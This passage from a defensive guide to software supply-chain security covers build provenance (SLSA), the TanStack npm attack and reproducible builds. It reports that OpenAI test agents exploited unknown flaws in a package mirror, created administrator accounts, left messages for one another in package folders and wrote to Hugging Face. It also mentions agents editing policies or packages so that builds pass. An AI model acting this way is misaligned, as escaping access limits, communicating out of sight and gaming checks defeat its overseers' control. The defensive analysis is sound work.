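Access limits have to hold against unknown flaws, because patching protects only against known ones. The July events show this. OpenAI blocked the flaw from June within two days of the outage, but the agents got out through different flaws only days later. Fast patching still clearly matters, and JFrog argues that the speed of repairs is now the leading factor in security.

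JFrog fixed the flaws in several rounds. According to JFrog's *Artifactory Self-Managed Releases*, version 7.161.15 of 27 July fixed several that an attacker could combine into a critical attack if the mirror allowed access without a login. Artifactory disables such access by default. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026) notes that the release notes credit OpenAI with finding eight of the flaws. JFrog fixed the flaw behind the substituted container image only in version 7.161.16 on 12 August, which fixed 21 flaws in all.

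JFrog's advisories include a credential renewal flaw that matches OpenAI's description of the one from June. Many of the other flaws affect support for a single package type, such as Rust, Terraform or Ansible. A team that uses only npm can avoid some of them by not setting up other package types on its mirror.

On 5 September, JFrog also turned off remote plugin installation by default. Plugins already on the server keep working after the upgrade, so an administrator who suspects a break-in has to look for them separately.

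JFrog updates its cloud service itself, but companies that host their own Artifactory have to install the fixes, and attackers target those that haven't. On 28 August, JFrog fixed a critical flaw, not mentioned in OpenAI's report, that could give an outsider administrator access without a login. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026) cites reports that attackers were already using it, and notes that the US cybersecurity agency added it to its list of exploited flaws on 2 September.

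### Stopping a run that changes shared infrastructure

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes what the team observed in May and the alarm on 27 June as warnings that OpenAI failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

It may be unfair to blame the person on call, who had to judge an unfamiliar situation while a test was running. A rule set in advance works better. Certain events on a mirror or shared cache should stop the run that caused them, without anyone having to decide how serious they are:

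- an agent's run creates an account, a plugin or a package folder;
- anyone writes to the mirror without logging in;
- a stored file changes while its name and version stay the same;
- the mirror contacts a server that isn't on its list of registries.

The first of these would have stopped the run on 26 June, when the agents created their administrator accounts, more than a week before the outage. If a run has already changed the mirror, the team should also pause every other run that uses it, because those runs may have downloaded altered files or read the first run's notes.

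False alarms will sometimes stop useful work. The events on this list should be rare on a mirror that agents can only read, so little work would probably be lost. In a cache that agents can write to, the same rule would trigger constantly, and people would soon turn it off.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's reported changes cover most of these rules, and some go further.

| Rule | During the incident | Change that OpenAI reports |
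|---|---|---|
| Separate credentials | Many runs shared one credential | Removed the shared credential from new runs in early July |
| Read-only access | Agents wrote files and, later, created folders without logging in | Blocked these environments from Artifactory on 20 July, then removed it from them |
| No view of other runs | Agents found one another's notes | Disabled 311 package folders that agents had used for messages |
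| No onward network route | The mirror could reach the internet | Barred high-risk runs from reaching the internet, directly or through another service |
| Prompt patching | Agents used flaws that JFrog didn't know about | Reported the flaws to JFrog, and is building regular tests that use its own models |
| Halt | Staff let the test continue after an alarm | Expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that a severe alarm is false |

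OpenAI also requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines, with network limits on each machine and separate limits on the whole group. It's working on a way to end a test automatically if the people it alerts don't respond. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company has also changed its alarms so that they reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

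Removing Artifactory is the most drastic change, but it doesn't eliminate every shared service. Some high-risk runs may still use a cached internet service for specific jobs. In May, agents used exposed credentials to write to Hugging Face through OpenAI's earlier web cache, so its replacement needs the same limits as a package mirror. OpenAI says it is isolating, restricting or replacing the services these runs can still reach, but it gives few details about how runs will get their packages.

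Most development teams can't give up their mirror, because their builds need new packages every week. But they can install packages before the agent starts, as Codex's cloud service does, and give the agent no connection to the mirror or credential for it. If the photo service's agent needs another package during a run, it has to stop and request it, and the team starts a new run after someone approves the request.

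## Signing a record of each build and checking it

Cline moved its npm publishing to OpenID Connect after the February incident so that there would be no stored publishing token to steal. TanStack already published that way, but on 11 May 2026 an attacker published 84 malicious versions of its packages, each with a valid signed record naming the correct repository and build service.

A signed record of a build is called a provenance attestation. Checking it catches many substitutions that a hash in a lockfile can't. How much the attestation proves depends on what else could run in the build during signing, and on whether anyone compares its fields with the expected values.

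### What the record contains

A plain signature on a file shows only which key signed it, so the signer and the user have to agree beforehand whether it means "we built this" or "this passed our tests". An attestation is a signed statement that includes the meaning. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) recommends the attestation format of in-toto, a framework for recording the steps that produce a piece of software. The in-toto format defines the general form of a signed statement about a file, and SLSA defines what a statement about a build has to contain.

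If the photo service's team releases it as a container image, the main fields look like this:

| Field | What it records | For the photo service |
|---|---|---|
| `subject` | Name and hash of the artifact | Hash of the finished image |
| `buildType` | The kind of build, which determines how to read the parameters | A GitHub Actions workflow |
| `externalParameters` | Everything that a user of the platform could choose | Repository, branch and workflow file |
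| `resolvedDependencies` | Files that the build fetched, as far as the platform knows | The exact source commit, perhaps the base image |
| `builder.id` | The platform that ran the build | GitHub's hosted machines |
| `metadata` | Run number, start time and finish time | The run that produced the image |

The signature covers the whole record, so changing any field afterwards invalidates the signature. Someone could still attach a genuine record to a different artifact, so a verifier has to hash the artifact and compare the result with `subject`.

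The source commit is listed as a dependency because a branch name such as `main` points to a different commit after each merge. The parameter records what the user requested, and the dependency entry records the commit it resolved to. Other dependencies, including the compiler, may be missing from the list because even SLSA's highest level only requires the platform to make its best effort to complete it.

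`externalParameters` deserves the closest check because an outsider might have influenced its values. SLSA advises verifiers to reject any parameter they don't recognise. It also advises against recording a list of build commands there, because the commands change too often for anyone to know the correct list. It's better to keep the commands in a file in the repository and record only the repository. Any commands an agent wrote then go through code review like any other change.

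### Signing without a stored key

Red Hat's *Who really built that?* (2026) explains why most teams never sign anything. A long-lived signing key attracts thieves, and if somebody steals it, every artifact it ever signed becomes suspect. Losing the key stops releases. Sigstore, a public signing service, avoids both problems by letting each job use a new key for a few minutes:

1. The release job asks the build platform for an identity token. On GitHub, this is a short-lived signed statement of which repository and workflow the job belongs to. (A workflow is the file that lists a job's steps.)
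2. The job creates a new pair of keys and sends the public key and the token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority.
3. Fulcio checks the token and issues a certificate that ties the key to that repository and workflow. The certificate expires within minutes.
4. The job signs the attestation and discards the private key.
5. Rekor, Sigstore's public log, stores an entry for the signature, which nobody can later change or remove unnoticed.

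A user who checks the artifact months later finds an expired certificate, but the log entry shows that the certificate was valid when the artifact was signed. In Red Hat's example, the verifier also confirms that the certificate names the expected repository and workflow. Maintainers can watch the log for unexpected signatures made in their project's name.

The identity token is the weak point because anyone who holds it can use it. A thief has very little time to do so, but that is enough if the thief's code is already running in the job.

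### The three build levels

SLSA 1.2, which came out in November 2025, grades builds from 1 to 3. Level 0 means no record at all.

| Build level | What it requires | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A record of how the build ran, possibly unsigned | Mistakes, such as building from a commit that isn't in the official repository |
| 2 | A hosted build platform that generates and signs the record | Changes to the artifact after the build |
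| 3 | A hardened platform that separates builds and keeps its signing secrets away from them | Changes during the build |

According to SLSA, forging a level 1 record is trivial, and forging a level 2 record takes a deliberate attack that "may be easy to perform". At level 3, an attacker has to exploit a vulnerability, which SLSA describes as beyond most attackers. That estimate seems less reliable since July, when OpenAI's agents found previously unknown flaws in a package mirror within days.

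Anything an agent builds on a developer's laptop stays below level 2, because level 2 excludes individual workstations. If a team's servers accept only artifacts with a level 2 record from the CI platform, an altered compiler on a laptop can't affect those servers directly.

The verifier keeps its own list of trusted platforms and the highest level it accepts from each, because it can't rely on the attestation alone for the level. It treats any platform missing from the list as level 1. SLSA's example includes a self-declared level 3 platform that the verifier trusts only to level 2.

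Smith (2025) recounts in *Supply Chain Robots, Electric Sheep, and SLSA* that the software company SAS made level 3 the target for most releases and found that reaching it required significant investment in the build platform. Support varies between platforms. GitLab's *SLSA provenance specification* labels its feature an experiment that isn't ready for production.

### What level 3 isolation means

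At level 3, the platform has to guarantee the following, even between two builds of the same project:

- A build can't read the platform's secrets, including the key that signs provenance.
- Builds that run at the same time can't affect each other, for example through shared memory.
- A build can't leave anything behind that affects a later one, so each starts in a fresh environment.
- A build can't place false entries in a cache that another build uses. The output has to be the same with the cache or without it.
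- The platform can't open a service that lets someone influence the build remotely, unless the provenance records every such interaction.

The platform itself must also generate or verify every field of the record, outside the machine that runs the build steps. The main exception is the artifact's hash, which the build may supply, since only the build can identify its output.

The condition about builds of the same project matters most for agents. The job that runs an agent and the job that publishes releases often belong to the same repository, as they did at Cline. A platform that only isolates different customers' builds from each other would let the agent's job corrupt the release.

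Some teams connect their own machines, called self-hosted runners, to a hosted service. SLSA's requirements apply to any machine that helps produce the provenance, including a runner that creates it or holds credentials for creating it. An agent that maintains such a runner could therefore cause every build on it to lose its level 3 status.

Level 3 doesn't stop a team from building something unsafe. The build can use the network, so it can download and run a malicious package. SLSA describes the guarantee as one for well-intentioned builds.

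### How the TanStack packages got valid records

The attack was part of a campaign that its organisers called Mini Shai-Hulud, which had already hit packages on npm and PyPI. According to heise online's *Supply chain attack on TanStack*, the security company Socket says the campaign began on 29 April and suspects a group known as TeamPCP.

According to SLSA's account, the attacker exploited three weaknesses in turn. One of TanStack's workflows ran code from outsiders' pull requests with the project's permissions. The attacker opened a pull request whose code placed altered files in pnpm's package cache. GitHub let the release workflow restore the same cache, as it had at Cline. When the release workflow next ran, the attacker's code ran inside it, took the job's identity token from memory and published straight to npm. TanStack's workflow had conditions for publishing, but the attacker's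 code bypassed them.

OSV's copy of the security advisory, *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), reports that 42 packages each received two malicious versions between about 19:20 and 19:26 UTC. Nobody had modified the release workflow, so a reviewer reading that file would have found nothing wrong.

Installing one of these versions ran a program that collected credentials for cloud services, GitHub, npm and remote servers. It also looked up which packages the victim maintained and republished them with the same malware, so the attack spread to more than 170 packages, including some published under the names of Mistral AI and UiPath. Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) reports that the intruders reached the company's GitHub environment but got no further. According to the advisory, anyone who installed an affected version that day should treat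 the machine as compromised and replace every credential the install could reach.

TanStack has since removed the risky type of workflow, pinned its GitHub Actions to exact commits and required stronger logins. It also added a tool that scans workflows for mistakes like this one.

### Why early reports said level 3

The malicious packages' attestations had valid signatures because the attacker had used the genuine token to get a genuine certificate from Sigstore. But a valid signature doesn't establish a SLSA level. Several reports described the packages as having "valid SLSA Build Level 3 attestations", probably because they confused the two. This is an easy mistake to make, since the record can look the same at every level.

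The SLSA project puts npm's built-in provenance at level 2 and points out that the attack broke three of the level 3 rules: one run poisoned another's cache, the attacker's code persisted into a later build, and a build step could reach the signing identity.

The rules on cache poisoning and signing secrets were in the published specification before the attack, so the objection that it is convenient for a standard to rule out a failure afterwards is weak here. Many people who saw valid provenance on an npm package had less protection than they thought.

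Level 2 still helps against lookalike packages. An outsider who registers one can't produce provenance from the real project's repository, so checking the provenance exposes the fake. To reach level 3 on GitHub, a project has to call a shared, reusable workflow for its builds instead of writing its own. Fewer people can then interfere with the build, but whoever controls the shared workflow has to be trustworthy.

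SLSA Level 3 would have blocked the poisoned cache, but it wouldn't have fixed the workflow that ran outsiders' code. According to SLSA, such a workflow can expose other credentials even when no build is involved.

### Checking the TanStack packages field by field

A careful verifier working through the record on 11 May would have found this:

| Check | Expected | Malicious packages | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
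| Signature | Valid, with a Sigstore certificate | Valid | Pass |
| Artifact hash | Same as in the record | Same | Pass |
| Repository | `TanStack/router` | `TanStack/router` | Pass |
| Workflow and branch | `release.yml` on `main` | `release.yml` on `main` | Pass |
| Builder | GitHub's hosted machines | GitHub's hosted machines | Pass |
| Outcome of the publishing run | Success | Failure, in both runs | Alarm |

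The hash matched because it was computed from the malicious file. pnpm's `no-downgrade` setting, which rejects a release with weaker evidence than earlier ones, would presumably also have let these packages through, because their evidence was as strong as that of earlier releases.

Only the last check would have raised an alarm. TanStack's tests had caught a problem and made both runs fail, but by then the packages had been published with the stolen token. The attestation doesn't include the outcome of the run, and standard verification tools don't look it up. A monitor would have to get the outcome from GitHub and compare it with npm's list of new releases. SLSA estimates that this would have detected the attack within minutes.

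That check takes little effort, and a team could apply it to any open-source package whose runs are public. But a run has no outcome until it finishes, so people who installed the packages in the first few minutes would have had no warning. An attacker who knows about the check will also try to keep the tests passing. The check would work better on a package mirror that holds back each new version until the run has finished successfully, a delay that fits easily within a one-day waiting period.

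### Records for the source and the build machine

Build provenance begins with a commit and takes it as given. SLSA 1.2 added a Source track, which covers how the commit came to exist. It has four levels:

| Source level | What it requires |
|---|---|
| 1 | The source is in a version control system |
| 2 | The repository keeps an unbroken history, and its host issues a record for each new revision |
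| 3 | The host continuously enforces the organisation's own rules on protected branches |
| 4 | Two trusted people agree to every change to a protected branch |

"Continuously" means that if somebody switches off a rule, merges a change and switches the rule back on, the host has to start counting again from the next protected revision. An agent with administrator rights on a repository could remove an inconvenient rule for a minute, but the records would show the gap.

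SLSA's Build track trusts the build platform, so the machine that runs the build gets much less scrutiny. The *Build Environment track* would add checks on that machine, which matters for compilers because a CI machine's starting image usually contains one. At level 1, the platform checks signed provenance for the image before starting a build machine from it. Level 2 adds measurements, which are hashes of what the machine loaded at startup, including its kernel and main file system. The platform compares these with signed reference values. At level 3, special hardware also attests to the integrity of the underlying host.

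The track is still a working draft, and SLSA warns on its current activities page that the requirements could change significantly. Even when finished, the track wouldn't examine the software in the image, so if an image's producer included a bad compiler, the measurements would still match the reference values. The same page lists a draft Dependency track, which would record how each outside package entered an organisation. Its top level would stop a hostile package from tampering with that record, and SLSA names the Shai-Hulud worm as an example of this kind of threat.

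### Turning the checks into a policy

An attestation has no effect until somebody compares it with an expectation. A verification policy is a written list of those expectations, which a program applies to every artifact. For the photo service, it could require:

- a signature from the team's CI platform, which the team trusts to level 3;
- the team's own repository, with the release workflow on the main branch;
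- no unfamiliar parameters;
- a source record of at least level 3 for the commit;
- a successful outcome for the run, which the policy program has to look up separately.

A team can write these values down directly for its own software. Outside packages are harder because someone has to find out what is normal for each one. A registry can store the maintainers' expectations, or a verifier can accept the values from the first version it checks and raise an alert whenever a later version's values differ. The second method takes little work, but it accepts anything that was wrong with the first version.

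SLSA lists three places where the check can run. It recommends checking in the registry at upload when possible, because that protects every user at once. Users can check again at download, which also catches a compromised registry. An independent monitor can check continuously, though somebody has to act on its findings. For the photo service, the most useful place is probably the server that deploys new versions, since an artifact that fails there never reaches a customer.

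The policy also needs protection. SLSA's list of threats includes an attacker who adds a second, hostile repository to the expected values. An agent might also edit the policy without malicious intent, just to get its build accepted. The policy file should stay outside the repositories that agents can write to, and changing it should require two people.

Checking every record for hundreds of dependencies takes more time than most organisations have. A verification summary attestation, or VSA, lets them share the work. A verifier examines the detailed records, applies its policy and signs a short statement of the result. The statement lists the artifact, the policy, the time of the check and the levels the verifier confirmed. Users then need to check only this statement. A company can also issue a VSA when it wants to keep the details of its builds private.

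*SLSA End-to-End With AMPEL & Friends* (2025), a guest post on SLSA's blog, shows one in use. It demonstrates a real release process on a joke program that certifies whether somebody built software on a Friday. Before building anything, the release job checks for a VSA, signed by the expected workflow, confirming that the commit meets Source level 3, and it stops if there isn't one.

A verification summary attestation (VSA) is only as reliable as the policy the verifier applies. A verifier that checked only the repository, workflow and builder would have signed a passing VSA for all 84 TanStack artifacts, and everyone relying on its summaries would have accepted the artifacts without seeing the details.

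### Keeping signing away from agents

On GitHub, any step of a job can request an identity token if the workflow gives that job the permission `id-token: write`. An agent running in such a job can sign anything as the project, and so can any package it installs. The permission therefore belongs in a small job that runs no agent, restores no cache and executes none of the project's code. A separate job, without the permission, builds and tests the software, and passes the finished file to the signing job only if the tests pass.

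This split would have stopped the TanStack releases as they were carried out, because the attacker's code and the token would never have been on the same machine, and the failed tests would have blocked publication. It wouldn't stop a poisoned build that passes its tests, since the signing job would sign the bad file, so separate caches are needed to guard against that.

### Reviewing build files that an agent wrote

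An agent that can't reach the signing job may still be able to edit the workflow file that defines it, so changes to workflow files, container descriptions, build scripts and lockfiles need a person's approval before they take effect. The reviewer should look especially for new permissions, caches in release jobs, and workflows that run outsiders' code.

SLSA Source level 4 accepts a change if the person who submitted it and the reviewer are two different trusted people, or if two trusted people reviewed it. A trusted person has to be human, so a change that an agent submits under its own account needs two human reviewers, while the same change needs only one if a developer submits it under their own name. This gives teams an incentive to hide the agent's involvement. They could remove that incentive by requiring two reviewers for all changes to build files.

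The specification lets an organisation exempt a "trusted robot", such as the update tool Dependabot, from review. SLSA's *Source* page defines such a robot as one whose identity and code no single person can influence. A coding agent that reads issues or web pages fits this definition poorly, because one outsider's text may be enough to change what it does. Exempting such an agent from review seems unwise, at least for changes to build files.

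Approval must also cover the final version. If an agent pushes another commit after the review, perhaps to fix a failing test, SLSA requires that commit to be reviewed too.

### Recording which agent acted

After an incident, a team needs to know which agent made a change, with which model and for whom. The simplest measure is to give each agent its own account on the repository platform, so that the platform authenticates the agent and records it in the history.

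Many projects use a label in the commit message instead. Attested Delivery's *Recording AI Authorship in Provenance* notes that the Linux kernel prescribes an `Assisted-by` line with the agent's name and model version. The kernel also forbids agents from adding the `Signed-off-by` line, with which a person certifies the right to contribute the code. These labels are useful for honest bookkeeping, but they can't serve as evidence against a misbehaving agent because the agent or its software can write anything in them. The same article describes a tool that changed an authorship label after the developer had last looked at it.

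Several people have proposed recording the agent in signed provenance. In *Proposal*, posted on SLSA's official issue tracker, razashariff suggested levels for agents that resemble the build levels. At the lowest level above zero, somebody would have signed the agent's code and hashed its tool definitions. At the highest, the code, tools, model and configuration would all have level 3 provenance.

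A related draft, "agent-commit", defines a build type for commits that agents make. It records the model, the tools, the sandbox policy and any other agents that took part, along with the network, file and process activity that a monitor observed. In *docs(agent-commit/v0.2): document ResourceDescriptor byproduct pattern*, tomjwxf (2026) proposed adding links to separately signed receipts for the decisions to allow or refuse an agent's actions. The program that intercepts the agent's actions would sign these receipts with a key the agent can't reach. This seems right, because an agent that signs its own log can leave things out.

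None of this is part of SLSA. Version 1.2 has no levels for agents, and SLSA's current activities page doesn't list an agent track. The agent-commit draft builds on SLSA's provenance format, but it is in an individual developer's repository.

Some organisations have started to experiment anyway. TODO Group (2026) describes a demonstration of OpenFab, which writes code from a request in ordinary language, runs checks on it and signs a provenance record if the checks succeed. A set number of people have to approve the result, and the record includes their approval. The agent's instructions are in a versioned file, so reviewers can see what it was told to do. Red Hat's system uses Sigstore to sign agent cards, documents that describe an agent to other programs. The signature shows which repository and workflow a card came from, but not what the agent did afterwards.

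### What a perfect record can't show

Suppose the photo service has level 3 builds, two reviewers for every commit and a strict policy. Its records then establish which platform built each file, which commit it was built from, and that other builds didn't interfere. If both reviewers missed a flaw in the source, the file contains that flaw even though its record is accurate.

An artifact's SLSA level doesn't depend on the levels of its dependencies, and the compiler counts as a dependency. This rule is deliberate, because otherwise a project could not reach a level until everything it used had reached it. The specification warns that anyone who follows the chain back will come to parts with no provenance, such as the compiler that compiled the compiler that compiled the compiler. If somebody tampered with GCC 14 before it went into the team's build image, every release of the photo service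 would contain the result of the tampering and still pass every check in the policy.

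## Rebuilding software and comparing the results

Building the same source again elsewhere and comparing the two files can reveal tampering that a provenance record can't show. If the files differ by even one bit, something besides the agreed source affected at least one of the builds. The cause is usually harmless, such as the time of day, so a team has to remove most of these differences before a mismatch can serve as a warning.

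### The procedure

Suppose the photo service's team wants to check a release before deploying it.

1. Choose the source by its commit hash, not by a branch or tag name.
2. Record the exact version, and preferably the hash, of the compiler, linker, libraries and packages.
3. Keep the build commands in a file in the repository, and run that file unchanged both times.
4. Build on two clean machines that different people administer, without restoring a cache on either.
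5. Compare the hashes of the two results.
6. If they differ, keep both files and look for the difference.

The Linux distribution Debian handles the second step with a `.buildinfo` file. Lamb and Zacchiroli explain in *Reproducible Builds* that this file lists the exact versions of the source and of everything the build depended on, and hashes of the results. Anyone can use it to recreate the build environment.

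To find how two builds differ, most people use diffoscope, which unpacks nested archives and converts binary formats into readable text. Comparing hashes shows only that the files differ, while diffoscope can show, for example, that the only difference is a date in one file three archives deep.

The second build can either copy the first build's environment or deliberately vary it. One of Debian's test services builds each package twice and changes more than 30 conditions between builds, such as setting the clock 18 months ahead and reversing the order in which the filesystem lists files. A separate service, reproduce.debian.net, follows the `.buildinfo` file as closely as it can. In a message to Debian's developers, Gevers, a member of the release team, calls the varied build a stress test and says the faithful rebuild is what matters to users, because it checks the files they install. A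 team can use varied builds to find problems during development and faithful rebuilds to check releases.

### Why honest builds differ

| Cause | How it gets into the file | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamps | C's `__DATE__` inserts the day of compilation, and archives store the time each file last changed | Leave the date out, or take it from `SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH` |
| Build paths | C's `__FILE__` can insert the folder where the build ran | GCC's `-ffile-prefix-map` option, which replaces the start of the path |
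| File order | A build script processes files in whatever order the filesystem lists them | Sort the list first |
| Archive metadata | `tar` stores the name of the user who ran the build | Set a fixed owner |
| Build identifiers | A compiler or linker adds an identifier that differs between builds | Use a fixed identifier, or remove the difference that changed it |
| Chance | Parallel tasks finish in a different order, or a program uses random numbers | Sort the results, or fix the starting value of the random numbers |

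`SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH` is an environment variable that holds a date as the number of seconds since the start of 1970. Tools that support it use this date instead of the clock. Teams usually take it from the latest commit or changelog entry, so both machines get the same value. Tools that ignore the variable need their own settings. Maven, a build tool for Java, has one called `project.build.outputTimestamp`, but *AROMA+* (Keshani, Rahmati et al., 2026) found only 9,603 uses of it in a sample of about 480,000 projects.

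Running both builds in identical containers removes differences in paths and user names, but not those caused by the clock or by chance. Lamb and Zacchiroli prefer to fix the build itself, so it gives the same result anywhere.

Differences in build identifiers can be confusing because they often result from some other difference. A linker may calculate the identifier from the whole program, including debugging information that a later step moves to a separate file. If only the debugging information differs, the finished programs will differ only in their identifiers, and diffoscope can't show why. Gevers warns Debian's maintainers about this because the service doesn't yet compare the separate debugging files.

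These familiar causes explained only a minority of mismatches in one large study. For *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?*, Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2025) searched 86,317 mismatched packages from nixpkgs, the main package collection for Nix, and found build dates in 14.8%, build identifiers in 2.2% and environment variables in 2.2%. All their automatic rules together explained 19.7% of the mismatches. Explaining the rest would require a person or a better tool.

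A change in one tool can affect thousands of packages. In June 2020, the share of Python packages in nixpkgs that reproduced fell by almost 90 percentage points, to 6%, because an update to pip had changed how it compiled Python files. The update wasn't malicious, but a compiler that had been tampered with might be detectable in the same way, because many unrelated packages would stop matching at once.

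### How much software reproduces

The rates vary widely between collections. The table's Nix figures come from Malka and colleagues, and those for F-Droid, a store for open-source Android apps, come from *Understanding Build Reproducibility in the F-Droid Ecosystem* (Nanni, Malka and colleagues, 2026). *No Snake Oil* (Dietrich and White, 2026) tested two rebuilding tools on popular Python packages, and Keshani and colleagues studied Maven Central, the main registry for Java.

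| What the researchers tried to rebuild | Rebuilt | Identical to the published file |
|---|---|---|
| 709,816 package builds from 17 snapshots of nixpkgs, 2017–2023 | Over 99% | 69% to 91%, depending on the snapshot |
| 18,904 F-Droid app versions that had reproduced before | 83.7% | 94% of those rebuilt (about 79% of all) |
| 10,449 PyPI releases without compiled parts, using the tool Macaron | 68.0% | 15.4% of those rebuilt (about 10% of all) |
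| The same PyPI releases, using Google's OSS Rebuild | 56.5% | 19.1% of those rebuilt (about 11% of all) |
| One random release from each of about 480,000 Maven projects | Automatic rebuilding feasible for 32% | 12% of those (about 4% of all) |

The low Maven figure partly reflects the sample, which includes many old releases from before Maven supported reproducible builds.

Nix does so well mainly because it records every input. Zwinger cites a rate of 99.99% for recreating Nix build environments, measured on more than seven million packages. The rate for finished packages is lower, at 69% to 91%, which shows that identical inputs don't guarantee identical outputs, since the build may still use the clock or depend on chance. A newer study by the same researchers, *A Decade of Software Reproducibility in the Nix Package Ecosystem* (Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann, 2026), covers 1,321,000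 builds, and its best result is 93% in 2024.

The F-Droid apps had all been reproduced at least once, so the failures show why builds that once worked later fail. Missing dependencies caused about 76% of the failed rebuilds, and missing source code another 10%. Among the apps that could still be built, age made little difference to whether the rebuild matched. A team that expects to check old releases therefore has to keep its own copies of the packages and tools those releases used.

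In *Reproducibility is Not Enough*, Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 34,005 packages from four language registries, using only information that an outsider could find. They built each package twice, and the two builds were byte-identical at least 93% of the time in every registry. But the researchers often couldn't tell exactly what the original author had built, or with which tools.

The next table shows their results for packages without provenance. A match here allows differences in archive metadata and in content that doesn't run, such as documentation.

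| Registry | Rebuild completed | Matched, of those completed | Matched, of all attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crates.io (Rust) | 74.7% | 87.4% | 65% |
| RubyGems (Ruby) | 70.9% | 79.4% | 56% |
| PyPI | 49.1% | 64.6% | 32% |
| npm | 50.9% | 52.9% | 27% |

Even the last column is generous, because the study left out packages that didn't link to a public repository.

Solarin and colleagues then examined 134 mismatches and tested each suspected cause by correcting it and rebuilding. The most common cause was a different version of a build tool or dependency. One Python package had been built with version 3.2.3 of Cython, which translates Python into C, but the rebuild used 3.2.6, which generated different C code. Another common cause was a CI workflow that edited the source or added files before packaging. Packages with compiled parts, including npm packages that use node-gyp, were especially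 likely to mismatch. The photo service depends on one of these npm packages, so its team should expect mismatches there first.

Provenance helped less than it appeared to. npm packages with provenance matched much more often, but when the researchers ignored the provenance records and found the same packages' source by other means, the overall share that matched fell by only 1.5 percentage points. Projects that publish provenance seem to have tidier builds in general. A record can also name the wrong commit for a rebuild. For version 1.5.2 of the Python package freezegun, the provenance named the commit that started the release workflow, but a later step updated the version number, so Macaron followed the record and built version 1.5.1.

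### Who rebuilds public software

Debian has gone furthest in requiring packages to be reproducible. In May 2026, it began blocking new packages from "testing", the branch that becomes the next stable release, if they don't reproduce (Gevers 2026, *bits from the release team*). It also blocks updates to packages that used to reproduce and no longer do. Maintainers can ask for an exception if they explain why they can't fix the problem. Linuxiac's *Debian Now Blocks Non-Reproducible Packages from Testing* reported at the time that more than 98% of packages in that branch reproduced on every type of processor.

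A user can also refuse packages that rebuilders have not confirmed. Reproducible Builds (2026), the project that coordinates much of this work, describes a tool called repro-threshold that intercepts each Debian download and requests signed confirmations from a set of rebuilders. It allows the installation only if enough of them confirm the package and every one of its dependencies. This strict rule may be practical for a small build image, since every package in the standard container for Debian's development version reproduced in June 2026.

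Other rebuilders cover less. For some apps, F-Droid compares its own build with the developer's and publishes the app only if the two match, so users have two separate parties to rely on. It also rebuilds apps after publication, but on a server it runs itself. IzzyOnDroid, another Android app repository, had reproducible builds for two-thirds of its apps in June and had just added an independent builder. Google's OSS Rebuild checks popular packages from several language registries and publishes signed results. In a test of 600 packages by Solarin and colleagues, OSS Rebuild verified 26% and their own tool 55%.

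*Lila* (Malka and Engelen, 2026) describes a shared reporting system of the same name for Nix. After each build, a participant's machine signs a report containing the hash of the build recipe and the hashes of the resulting files. It sends the report to one central server, where anyone can look for disagreements between reports. Lila has collected more than 150,000 reports. The server couldn't forge a builder's signature, but it could presumably leave out a report.

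### What agreement among rebuilders is worth

Suppose an attacker has replaced a published package, and a user will install it only if three rebuilders confirm it. Suppose also that the attacker has a 5% chance of controlling each rebuilder and making it confirm the false file. (The 5% is only for illustration.) If the three are independent, the chance that the attacker controls all of them is:

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125, or 1 in 8,000

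If the user accepts two confirmations out of three, the attacker needs to control only two rebuilders:

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725, or about 1 in 138

If an attacker has an independent 5% chance of controlling each of three rebuilders, they are 58 times as likely to control at least two as to control all three. But if all three must agree, any one of them can block an update. The attacker has about a 14% chance of controlling at least one, and rebuilders also break down for ordinary reasons. Requiring all three to agree may suit a compiler that a team updates twice a year, while two out of three seems more practical for packages that change every week.

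Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the rebuilders fail independently. Suppose that the publisher and all three rebuilders start from the same base image, and that there is a 1% chance that someone has altered its compiler to insert the attacker's change. The chance of a false confirmation from all three is then:

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.000125 = 0.0101, or about 1 in 99

That chance is about 81 times the original figure, and adding more rebuilders can't bring it below 1%. If the whole 5% risk came from the shared image, three confirmations would give no more assurance than one, and the chance would be 400 times the original figure.

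Sharing a compiler is hard to avoid, because a bit-for-bit match usually requires the same compiler version and most people get it from the same distributor. Malka and colleagues downloaded every package's build environment from Nix's official cache. A match in their results therefore shows that a package can be reproduced from its source with those tools, but it doesn't test the tools themselves. Debian's rebuilders have a similar limitation when they install the compiler version listed in the `.buildinfo` file.

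Independent rebuilders are still useful because many attacks affect only one machine or one organisation. DevGuard, a software security project, builds its container images on both GitHub's machines and a GitLab server for the German government, then compares the hashes. An intruder on one platform would cause a mismatch. However, if both platforms use the same compromised compiler, the hashes will match even though both images are compromised. Detecting this requires a test with a different compiler.

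A team should also look for less obvious connections between its builders, such as a shared package mirror or administrator account. If the same coding agent maintains both builders, one prompt injection could affect both.

### What a rebuild reveals about an agent's changes

A clean rebuild starts from the repository, so whether it exposes an agent's change depends mostly on where the agent made it.

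| What the agent changed | Result of a clean rebuild from the repository |
|---|---|
| The compiler on a developer's laptop | Exposes the change if it affected this artifact |
| A file in `node_modules` | Exposes the change, because the rebuild installs the published package |
| An entry in a build cache | Exposes the change, provided that the rebuild doesn't use the cache |
| The base image that both builds use | Repeats the change |
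| Source code, the lockfile or the build instructions, once committed | Repeats the change |

If an agent fixes a failing test by editing a package in `node_modules` on a developer's laptop, a release built there will contain the edit, but a rebuild elsewhere won't. The developer can then use diffoscope to find the altered file. If the agent instead commits a build script that makes the same edit, both builds will include it and their hashes will match, so only a reviewer could catch it.

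A match therefore shows that building the repository in the agreed environment produces the artifact, so reviewing the repository is worthwhile. It doesn't show that the tools on the agent's machine are free of tampering. A compiler altered to change only login programs would compile the photo service correctly, and the rebuild would match.

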